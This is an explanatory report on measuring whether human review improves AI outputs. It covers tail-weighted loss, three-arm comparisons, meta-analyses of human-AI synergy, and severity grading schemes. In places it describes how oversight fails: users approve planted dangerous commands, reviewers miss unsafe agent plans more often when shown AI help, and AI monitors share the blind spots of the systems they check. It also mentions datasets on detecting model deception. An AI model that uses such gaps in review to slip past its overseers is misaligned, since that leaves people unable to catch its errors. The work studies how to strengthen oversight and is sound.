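# Tail-weighted metrics for judging whether human reviewers improve AI outputs

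## What human review of AI outputs is, and how an average can misjudge it

Human review of an AI output means that a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. For example, a doctor might read a machine-written visit note before signing it, or a programmer might look at a command before a coding assistant runs it. Such review is one part of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated systems. Human review is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

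The European Union will soon require this kind of oversight for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system under the AI Act must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

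Evaluators tend to test whether human review improves AI outputs by comparing average scores with and without it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods object in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that average gains can mask rare but severe failures. In their experiment, nursing students and nurses judged how worrying a patient's condition was. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. If misleading predictions are rare, the average over all cases will still show an improvement.

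### Forms of review

Reviewers' powers vary. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit should state whether the reviewer may correct a result, reject an output, approve continued operation or stop the system. Reviewers of single outputs usually approve or reject them, edit them, or override them.

Some human reviewers approve or reject each output. For example, Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can show the user a command and wait for permission to run it. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate is not a problem in itself, since most commands are harmless. But when the company tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command,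 only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The participants had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the figures to argue for an automated alternative.

An editing reviewer changes the draft and uses the result. Some clinics now have software that drafts the visit note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician corrects the draft before filing it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at a Californian medical centre and counted 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements of words. Many tools let the reviewer either edit or approve. *AgentClick* (2026) describes one in which an AI agent drafts an email, then waits for a person to edit or approve it.

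A reviewer overrides an AI by replacing its answer with a different decision. For example, some judges see a recommendation from a risk-scoring tool when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and they can override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which judges followed the tool 70% of the time. Overrides do not always correct mistakes. The same review cites work in which some judges outperformed the algorithm and others did worse.

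In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles for a reviewer, across all these forms, by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A reviewer is a "gate" if the process needs their sign-off before any output takes effect. A reviewer is a "switch" if the output stands unless they step in, as with an operator watching a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. A careless reviewer at a gate leaves a long record of approvals and one at a switch leaves no record, but in both cases the AI's output goes through unchanged. Baum and Laux conclude that clicking "approve" every time without real judgment is not in itself oversight. A log of approvals is therefore poor evidence that review works, and someone has to look at the outputs to find out.

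### The terms

The *draft* is the AI output before a person reviews it. The *reviewed output* is whatever goes into use after the person has approved, edited, replaced or rejected the draft. The two can differ greatly. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting, found that they started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 replies and from a blank page for the rest. In one case, the AI drafted a reply advising a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician wrote four weeks and added what could follow if the value came back high. When a reviewer rejects a draft and nobody writes a replacement, the reviewed output is no reply, and the evaluator has to score that too.

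A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an output is; higher is worse. The term comes from statistical decision theory. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Loss function* defines it as the cost of a particular decision given a particular state of the world. Loss depends on both, so a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy does little harm to a patient who will never need the drug.

A *severe error* is an error at or above a harm threshold that the evaluators set before the study, so that they can't choose the threshold that makes the results look best. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) gives an example of a severe error that wasn't caught: a reporter lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI had invented.

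A check that removed those quotes and left the story otherwise sound would have been a *rescue*, meaning that the draft had a severe error and the reviewed output had none. The *rescue rate* is the share of drafts with severe errors that reviewers rescue. An *introduced error* is a severe error in the reviewed output that the draft did not have. One number cannot represent both rescues and introduced errors, because they are not opposites. If a clinician corrects a dangerous dose but types the name of the wrong drug in the same edit, the output still contains a severe error, so the edit counts as an introduced error and not as a rescue. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of oversight of clinical AI, handles this by recording for every case whether the original error persists and whether a new problem appears.

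Finally, the *tail* is the small share of outputs with the largest losses, say the worst 1%.

### Three reviewers and 10,000 drafts

An invented example shows how the choice of measure can change which reviewer looks best. An AI writes 10,000 drafts, of which 9,900 are ordinary, with a loss of 5 each, and 100 contain a severe error, with a loss of 100 each. The threshold for a severe error is a loss of 50. Without review, the total loss is 9,900 × 5 + 100 × 100 = 59,500, or a mean of 5.95 per draft.

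Reviewer A improves every ordinary draft slightly, reducing its loss from 5 to 4, but misses all the severe errors. Reviewer B leaves the ordinary drafts alone and looks only for severe errors, finding 60 of the 100 and reducing the loss from each to 5. Reviewer C does what B does, but also turns 20 ordinary drafts into severe errors, each with a loss of 100.

| Review | Ordinary outputs | Severe errors (loss 100) | Total loss | Mean loss |
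|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 at 5 | 100 | 59,500 | 5.95 |
| A | 9,900 at 4 | 100 | 49,600 | 4.96 |
| B | 9,960 at 5 | 40 | 53,800 | 5.38 |
| C | 9,940 at 5 | 60 | 55,700 | 5.57 |

A ranks first by the mean, B second and C third. B ranks first by the count of severe errors, C ranks second, and A is no better than having no reviewer. A leads on the mean because it improves far more drafts. It saves one point on each of 9,900 drafts, or 9,900 points in total, while B saves 95 points on each of 60 drafts, or 5,700. C saves the same 5,700 but loses 1,900 on the 20 spoiled drafts.

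A would have the better (lower) mean even if B caught every severe error. If B brought all 100 down to 5, every output would score 5, for a mean of 5.00. A's mean is 4.96, even though A prevented no severe errors.

C removed severe errors from 60 drafts but introduced them in 20 others, so the total fell from 100 before review to 60 after. Twenty people who would have received a harmless output now receive a dangerous one. Comparing only the totals would miss these new errors and suggest that C had caught 40.

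### Whether the mean is wrong

The mean may still be the right measure. If the losses measure harm correctly, A is the better reviewer. A loss of 100 is then 20 times as bad as a loss of 5, reducing a loss from 5 to 4 spares someone a small but real harm, and A prevents 9,900 units of harm while B prevents 5,700. Preferring A follows the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, estimated in practice by a sample average. Gutmann's University of Edinburgh course notes on decision making call this the expected loss principle. Someone who accepts the numbers in the table and still prefers B needs a better reason than that some losses are called "severe".

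The most common reason is that the recorded losses are not harms, because evaluators often record what is easy to count. In speech recognition, for example, the standard score is the word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words actually spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that this counts "gonna" in place of "going to" as an error like any other. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give a dangerous example, in which a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the transcript has "there isn't". An error like this in a long consultation hardly changes the score, though it reverses the meaning. Two clinicians rated 298 pairs of true and machine-transcribed patient utterances for clinical impact. Neither the word error rate nor the other existing metrics that Ellis and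 colleagues tried tracked those ratings well.

Counting a reviewer's edits has the same defect. Guo and colleagues' examples include a change from "right arm" to "R arm" and a change from "one pump" to "500 mg" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug. Both replace a word or two, but only the second affects what the patient takes. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studies volunteers who edit AI-written narration of videos for blind viewers. In a paper-folding video, changing one number, from "45 degrees" to "90 degrees", corrected a wrong instruction.

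Real reviewers are seldom as one-sided as A. Most of the edits that Guo and colleagues coded were about clinical facts such as orders, symptoms and medication, and only 7.2% were about language and style. Their sample shows what clinicians changed, but it cannot show how many dangerous errors they left in place.

In the example, the losses would not have to be very far off for the ranking to flip. If a severe error does 170 points of harm instead of 100, B's 60 rescues save 165 points each, or 9,900 in all, and A and B tie at a mean of 5.66. Above 170, B leads. If the severe loss stays at 100, B overtakes A once A's small improvements are worth less than about 0.58 of a point each instead of a full point. Few harm scales are accurate enough to rule out errors of that size, so a ranking like the one in the table may depend more on the scale than on the reviewers.

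Even if the scale scored every error perfectly, people might still decline to trade a few disasters against many small conveniences, particularly when the two fall on different people. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022), which discusses forecasts and evacuation orders, remarks that communities cannot be kept safe "on average". Its decision-theoretic remedy is to replace the usual squared-error loss with one that fits the consequences, such as an asymmetric loss that penalises a miss in one direction more heavily. Another remedy is to keep the losses as they are and report a measure of the tail alone beside the mean. Either remedy requires someone to state openly how much worse a severe error is, whereas averaging convenient scores sets that weight by accident.

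In a sound evaluation, the evaluators set the loss scale, the threshold for a severe error and the comparisons before collecting data. They compare the reviewed outputs with at least the unreviewed drafts, and also with the work of people without AI if the question is whether to use the AI at all. They sample enough severe errors to measure how review affects them, or plant known ones, and they examine the cases where the AI does well separately from those where it fails, as Morey, Rayo and Woods advise in AI Frontiers. Graders score each draft and its reviewed output without knowing which is which. The evaluators count rescues and introduced errors separately. They also record when each defect was found and break the results down by severity, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI-generated research work. They then report the mean and a tail measure, and decide whether to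 keep the review, drop it or focus it on the riskiest drafts.

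## What to compare reviewed outputs with

To judge a review process, a study should score the same kind of task in three conditions, or arms: the AI alone, a person alone, and the AI with a person reviewing its drafts. Comparing the reviewed outputs with the untouched drafts shows what the reviewer adds, and comparing them with the work of unaided people shows what the AI adds. If a study leaves out an arm, a review process can look good even when the AI or a person alone would have done better.

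Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that had all three arms. Participants from the same pool did several tasks through the same interface, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Two of the tasks came out very differently:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
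| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People did better with the AI than without it on both tasks. But on the hotel reviews, they scored four points below the AI alone, so their changes made its answers worse overall. Without the AI-alone arm, the researchers would have seen the 14-point gain but missed the four-point loss.

The hotel reviews are a case of *augmentation*: person and AI together do better than the person alone. The bird images are a case of *synergy*: person and AI together do better than whichever of the two is better alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write synergy as two inequalities. If X is the truth, H the person's unaided answer, A the AI's answer and F the final decision, synergy requires both

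Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Augmentation requires only the inequality with H. The inequality with A tests whether review makes the final output better than the draft. It can hold without augmentation. For example, a reviewer may turn bad drafts into mediocre outputs but might have done better working without the drafts.

### Getting the missing arms

The AI-alone arm takes little extra work when the reviewer receives a finished draft, because the organisation can keep a copy of each draft and have graders score it alongside the reviewed output. The person-alone arm takes more work, since someone who has not seen the draft must do the whole task again.

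When a person and an AI work through a task together, as when an engineer redirects a coding agent halfway, there is no untouched AI draft to compare with. Someone has to rerun the task with a person alone and with the agent alone, which is expensive. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) works out how to spend a limited budget on such reruns. Suppose T is the score of the joint work, Y_H is the score a person alone would have got, and Y_A is the score the agent alone would have got. The joint process is worth keeping if the averages of T − Y_H and T − Y_A both exceed the margin the organisation requires, but only T is known without a rerun.

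Their method gives each task one probability of being rerun by a person and another of being rerun by the agent, then picks the reruns at random with those probabilities. A model fitted to a small pilot predicts the missing scores, and the reruns correct its predictions. Each correction is weighted by the inverse of its rerun's probability, so a rerun that had a one-in-five chance counts five times. Poor predictions therefore make the estimated gain noisier, but it is still right on average. Within each arm, the best probability is proportional to √(s/c), up to a maximum of 1, where s is the expected squared error of the prediction for that task and c is the cost of the rerun. More of the budget goes to the comparison that is harder to settle, either because it is noisy or because the gain is close to the required margin. The method can do worse than simpler ones when the two comparisons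 are about equally hard to settle.

Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed existing data. In six clinical settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, a person and AI together did better than either alone.

The score T could measure severe errors instead of average quality, with 1 for an output that has none and 0 for an output that has at least one. The average of T − Y_A is then the share of drafts from which reviewers remove all severe errors minus the share in which they introduce one where there was none. The same design would work, but it would need far more tasks if severe errors are rare.

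### A second model as reviewer

It is worth adding a fourth arm in which another AI model reviews the drafts. If the second model catches as many severe errors as a person does, then review is useful but may not need a person. Anthropic makes this kind of argument for replacing approval prompts with an automated check, and a study that compares human review only with no review cannot settle it.

Adding a person to an AI reviewer may also not improve the review. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues of CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in other models' outputs. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI overseer may share blind spots with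 the system it checks. A second model could then match a person's average while missing the same severe errors as the first, so an evaluator should compare which errors each reviewer catches as well as how many.

### What two meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have twice pooled the evidence on people working with AI. Both times they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two arms' average scores in standard deviations. A positive g means the person and AI together did better than the comparison arm.

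In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had all three arms. On average, they found augmentation (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but not synergy, since the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to review.

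The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If that is right, review will tend to improve average scores least where the AI is strongest.

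Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It was negative when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but the positive estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and did not differ significantly from zero. Editing a draft letter is more like the creative tasks, so the negative average may not apply to it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published the successor in *AutoAnalysis* in October. They had AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results the same way. The new analysis covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation was again positive (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy again negative (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

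The synergy estimate is based on much less data than the size of the collection suggests. This time the researchers included experiments without an AI-alone arm, and only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes had one. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether the people improved on the AI or made its results worse. The 171 come from 54 experiments, and removing eight outliers moves the estimate to −0.20, close to the 2024 figure. Vaccaro and colleagues add that experiments with an AI-alone arm may differ systematically from the rest. The method also has a small bias. It compares the combination with the human-alone or AI-alone arm, whichever scored better, and that arm's score was probably raised a little by chance. The baseline is therefore slightly too high when the two arms are close.

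Synergy can occur in a particular job even when the average is below zero. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with help from a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of person and model alone. The person and the model each had recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm even when working alone, so the gain is what they added to each other beyond that algorithm.

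### When the AI gets better and the reviewed work does not

An experiment at Yale shows how including an AI-alone arm can change the conclusion as models improve. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. On self-contained analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it, so AI clearly augmented their work.

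Merali also had the graders mark answers the models produced on their own. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged above 6. People working with the models averaged about 4.35 regardless of which model they had. Their work scored higher than the weakest models' own answers, which got between 3.3 and 3.7, but well below what the strongest models produced alone.

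The experiment did not quite test review, because participants had a chatbot to use as they liked rather than a finished draft to check. Some may never have seen an answer as good as the one the graders marked. Merali acknowledges in a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, that the experiment was not designed to explain the pattern. Readers there objected that the data points are noisy, that the flat line may depend on two outliers, and that without error bars they could not tell a true absence of improvement from a lack of data. The gap between people with the strongest models and those models alone is more striking than the flatness of the line. But all of these results are average grades, so a consultant who turned a 6 into a 4 while removing an invented figure that would have ruined the client would count only as a loss.

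### Why Hedges' g hides rare rescues

The meta-analyses have the same blind spot, and the formula shows why. To compute Hedges' g, one subtracts one arm's mean score from the other's and divides by their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the arms:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If lower scores are better, as with losses, one flips the sign. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Dividing by s removes the units, so an experiment on diagnostic accuracy can be pooled with one on essay grades.

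Of the two invented reviewers, A only polishes ordinary drafts and B only rescues drafts with severe errors. If each output counts as one observation, g compared with no review is 0.10 for A and 0.07 for B. Both effects would look negligible, and B scores lower than A despite preventing 60 disasters.

For a reviewer like B, g depends only on how often severe errors occur before and after review, not on how severe they are. If a severe error had a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, B would prevent over a hundred times as much harm, but g would still be 0.07. The standard deviation and the difference between the means both grow in proportion to the gap between a severe loss and an ordinary one, so the gap cancels out.

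Real experiments usually compute g from participants' scores, and each participant sees only a limited number of items. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some experiments in their 2024 sample estimated accuracy from as many as 500 distinct images, and others from as few as 15. If 1% of cases lead to a severe error, a random set of 15 has an 86% chance of containing none, and the experiment then can't measure whether reviewers correct such errors.

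A referee raised this problem before publication, in a report that Nature Human Behaviour released with the article in its *Peer Review Information* file. The report was on the first version, which used a ratio of average scores instead of Hedges' g. The referee argued that society insists on human involvement in high-stakes settings because "we are worried about tail performance", and that the ratio did not capture it. The referee added that even an error rate of 1% or 0.1% can cripple a software system, and that human supervision can protect against such errors. The editor took up the point and asked how the test could account for cases where rare errors matter.

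The authors dropped the ratio and replied that the comment no longer applied directly, but agreed that it was important for many of the studies they had analysed. They responded by reporting augmentation as well as synergy, since people may have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons. They also added a passage to the discussion saying that including people may be desirable even where AI is better on average, if they reduce the number of "rare but very undesirable errors". For such cases, they proposed composite measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error.

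Augmentation compares the average performance of people using AI with that of people alone. It doesn't measure whether anyone caught the AI's rare errors, so it doesn't answer the referee's objection. A composite measure would answer it if errors were weighted correctly by the harm they cause, but the meta-analysis pools whatever the original experimenters measured, such as accuracy or quality. The referee also gave no evidence that supervisors do catch the rare errors. The negative synergy figures are therefore good evidence that adding a person often lowers average performance, but very weak evidence about whether it makes severe errors more or less common.

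### Comparing people and AI item by item

To see whether people catch what the AI misses, researchers have to record who was right on each item. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this for 3,957 items from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer. They define two quantities:

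- opportunity: Ω = Pr(human right, AI wrong)
- risk: R = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

Someone who picked the right source whenever either was right would reach a ceiling accuracy of Pr(AI right) + Ω. Replacing every AI answer with the human one would give an accuracy of Pr(AI right) + Ω − R. The ceiling is therefore higher than the accuracy of the better source by the smaller of Ω and R.

Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and unassisted people on 62.5%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, or about 500 (the opportunity). The model was right and the people wrong on 15.5% (the risk). Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would score 78.0%, which is the ceiling. The model and the people had nearly the same average accuracy but were wrong on quite different items, which is called complementarity.

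Shi and colleagues also compared using a person as the other source with using a second model. The correlation between errors was 0.41 when people were paired with a model and 0.60 when Sonnet was paired with Google's Gemini, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. The ceiling was 78.1% to 79.1% with people and 74.9% with the two models. This is some evidence that people catch errors a second model would miss. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and both answered the questions independently instead of reviewing each other's work.

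An opportunity becomes a rescue only if the person's correct judgement ends up in the final output. Campagner and colleagues sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the person's own judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision are each right or wrong. If the final decision always matches their shared answer when the person and the AI agree, the improvement over the AI alone is the share of items on which the person rightly overrides the AI minus the share on which they wrongly override it. In clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a large AI advantage can make people less ready to correct the AI, so the opportunity can go unused.

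### How much of the opportunity people realise

One way to use the opportunity is to accept the AI's answer when it is confident and ask people otherwise. Jain and colleagues tried this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from AI-written responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human answers for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

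This result counts as synergy, even though the AI was clearly better on average. When people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its verdict, they reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences, and the combination reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

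The approach has worked less well on more varied tasks. Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on 1,886 items covering specialist knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. On the 952 items in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points is about four items, and the study was far too small to establish it. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so a larger gain was possible. But the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception datasets its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even with the best selection rule for each, chosen after the fact, the average result was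 0.3 points below the better single source.

In these combinations, the person usually answers without seeing the AI's answer, whereas a reviewer sees it, and that changes which errors they catch. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. They gave other raters the question broken into subtasks, most of which Gemini had already filled in.

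| Help given | Right overall | Right where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | – |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | – |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy moved by two points at most, while accuracy on the items the AI got wrong fell from about 36% to about 21%. With the candidate answers from Sonnet, people corrected roughly 220 fewer of the model's errors and agreed with it on roughly 190 more items where it was right. The two changes nearly cancel in the average, but they are not equivalent for anyone who wants review to catch errors, since the AI's answer was already right on the 190. Fewer wrong overrides are a real benefit, but not reviewing those items would have the same benefit. The ceiling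 also drops, from 78.0% to about 72.4%, because people are right on fewer of the items the model gets wrong.

The same thing happened on the items most like severe errors. Without help, raters missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans in a set of tasks for AI agents. With help, they missed 18.8% or 15.1%, depending on the method, but did better on the safe plans.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not be the only cause of the difference. They also scored people against the model's separate answer to the question, which was not always the advice a rater saw. But Jain and colleagues' results make a causal reading more plausible. They split their raters into separate groups and varied what the fact-checker showed. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it had wrong. For raters who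 saw only search results and quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where its uncertainty was high. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People did not become less accurate where the model was wrong, but most of their improvement came from adopting answers the model already had.

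The benefit of showing evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after more practice, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them worse. An evaluation of review therefore needs to measure unassisted people again from time to time, because comparing against an old baseline would count what people have learned as a benefit of the AI.

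All three item-level studies score each answer as right or wrong and weight every item equally, so missing a sabotage attempt counts the same as missing a wrong detail about a local custom. An opportunity of 12.7% could consist almost entirely of harmless errors or include every dangerous one. The studies also concern frequent errors. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. A reviewer who knows that the AI is wrong a third of the time may well read more carefully than one who meets a severe error once in a thousand drafts.

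The formulas also work for severe errors if "wrong" means "contains a severe error". The final output then replaces the human answer, opportunity becomes the share of all drafts from which reviewers remove every severe error, and risk becomes the share in which they introduce a severe error. Both measures require graders to decide first which errors are severe.

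## Grading errors by severity

A severity scale sorts errors into a few levels, such as minor, major and critical, so evaluators can count the worst ones separately. The levels should depend on how much an error could harm the people who rely on the output, not on how much of the text is wrong. In the marking scheme of Transius, a translation research centre in Geneva, even a punctuation error can be critical if it falls in a sensitive passage.

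In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) graded errors as minor, major or critical in AI-written letters that explain treatment recommendations to cancer patients. A minor error is an inaccurate term or clumsy phrase that doesn't affect safety. A major error could make the patient misunderstand something important but probably wouldn't cause harm. A critical error could harm the patient, for example by giving wrong therapy instructions or leaving out an essential safety warning. One critical error makes a letter unacceptable for clinical use.

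Severity levels can also correspond to actions. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), physicians graded AI-written medical texts from 1 to 4. A level 1 text needs no expert review, level 2 makes review optional, level 3 requires it, and level 4 means an expert must rewrite the text. Tying levels to actions makes it easy to set the threshold for severe errors before the study, with levels 3 and 4 counted as unsafe.

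Graders will interpret short definitions differently, so the scale also needs anchor examples, sample errors labeled with the correct severity level and the reason for it. In a visit note, writing "cough for four days" instead of "three days" might be the anchor for minor, and leaving out a penicillin allergy the anchor for critical. Pakull and colleagues gave their seven oncologists worked examples, a decision tree, a training session and five practice letters.

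Written rules seem to make severity grades much more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of AI models grade how much it would matter if a clinical note left out various facts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.18 without a written rubric and 0.66 with one, though the models and facts also differed between the two runs. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 errors between them. They gave the same grade as the study for 25 and were one level off for the other seven, a difference that matters if it crosses the threshold for severe errors.

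### Hiding which text is the draft

Graders who know that an expert has checked a text may go easier on it. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) therefore had professional translators grade unlabeled human and machine translations in random order. A study of human review can do the same with drafts and reviewed outputs, after removing tracked changes, signatures and timestamps.

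It is less clear whether one grader should see both versions. Pakull and colleagues showed each oncologist only one version of each case. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tested showing graders two translations side by side, and found that they agreed more and marked errors more consistently. Side-by-side grading helps measure review because an error the reviewer left alone is likely to get the same grade in both versions. But graders can also see what changed and may guess which version came second.

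### Omissions

An omission leaves nothing in the output for a grader to mark, so Freitag and colleagues had graders mark the missing words in the source text. This works only if graders have the source, which for a visit note means the recording or transcript of the consultation. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

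The severity of an omission depends partly on whether the fact appears elsewhere in the document. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Only 71 attempts passed their checks, and the others often failed because the note still contained the fact elsewhere. A grader should look for such repetitions before calling an omission critical.

AI graders are especially poor at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of notes identical except for one planted error. Depending on the design, the AI graders scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. AI graders did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note, but the two methods that did this still caught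 only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human graders may need such a list less.

### How translators score severity

Many studies of machine translation grade errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that grew out of an EU-funded project. The grader marks each faulty passage and gives it a type, such as accuracy or style, and a severity, which W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines as the error's effect on the usability of the text. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe four levels with default multipliers:

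- neutral (0): a matter of preference, or not the translator's fault
- minor (1): limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is
- major (5): a serious effect, for example because the meaning has changed
- critical (25): the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or there is a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm

The score is then:

penalty = sum over all errors of (severity multiplier × weight of the error type)

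score = 100 × (1 − penalty / number of words)

If every error type has a weight of 1, a 1,000-word text with four minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 9 and scores 99.1. The client sets the pass mark in advance. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translations might require 99.5, or at most 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, while a buyer of informal technical help might accept 97.2.

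Dividing by length can hide a severe error. A 10,000-word contract with one critical error and no others has 2.5 penalty points per 1,000 words, so it scores 99.75 and passes even the legal threshold. Many organisations prevent this by failing any text that contains a critical error.

The multipliers vary between schemes. *LQM* (2026), a variant, keeps 1, 5 and 25. According to the Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), EU officials who mark contractors' work use 50, 150 and 1,500, then divide by the number of characters. With a type weight of 1, a single critical error in a 1,500-character sample lowers the mark from 100 to 0.

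| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Critical ÷ minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older MQM advice | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Lommel and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Directorate-General for Translation | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 30 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | none | – |

Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected graders of general texts to disagree about it. They kept a weight of 25 only for passages too garbled to grade error by error. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping rankings stable with telling translation systems apart. That is a sensible way to rank systems, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times the harm of a minor one.

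### Why edit distance is a poor substitute

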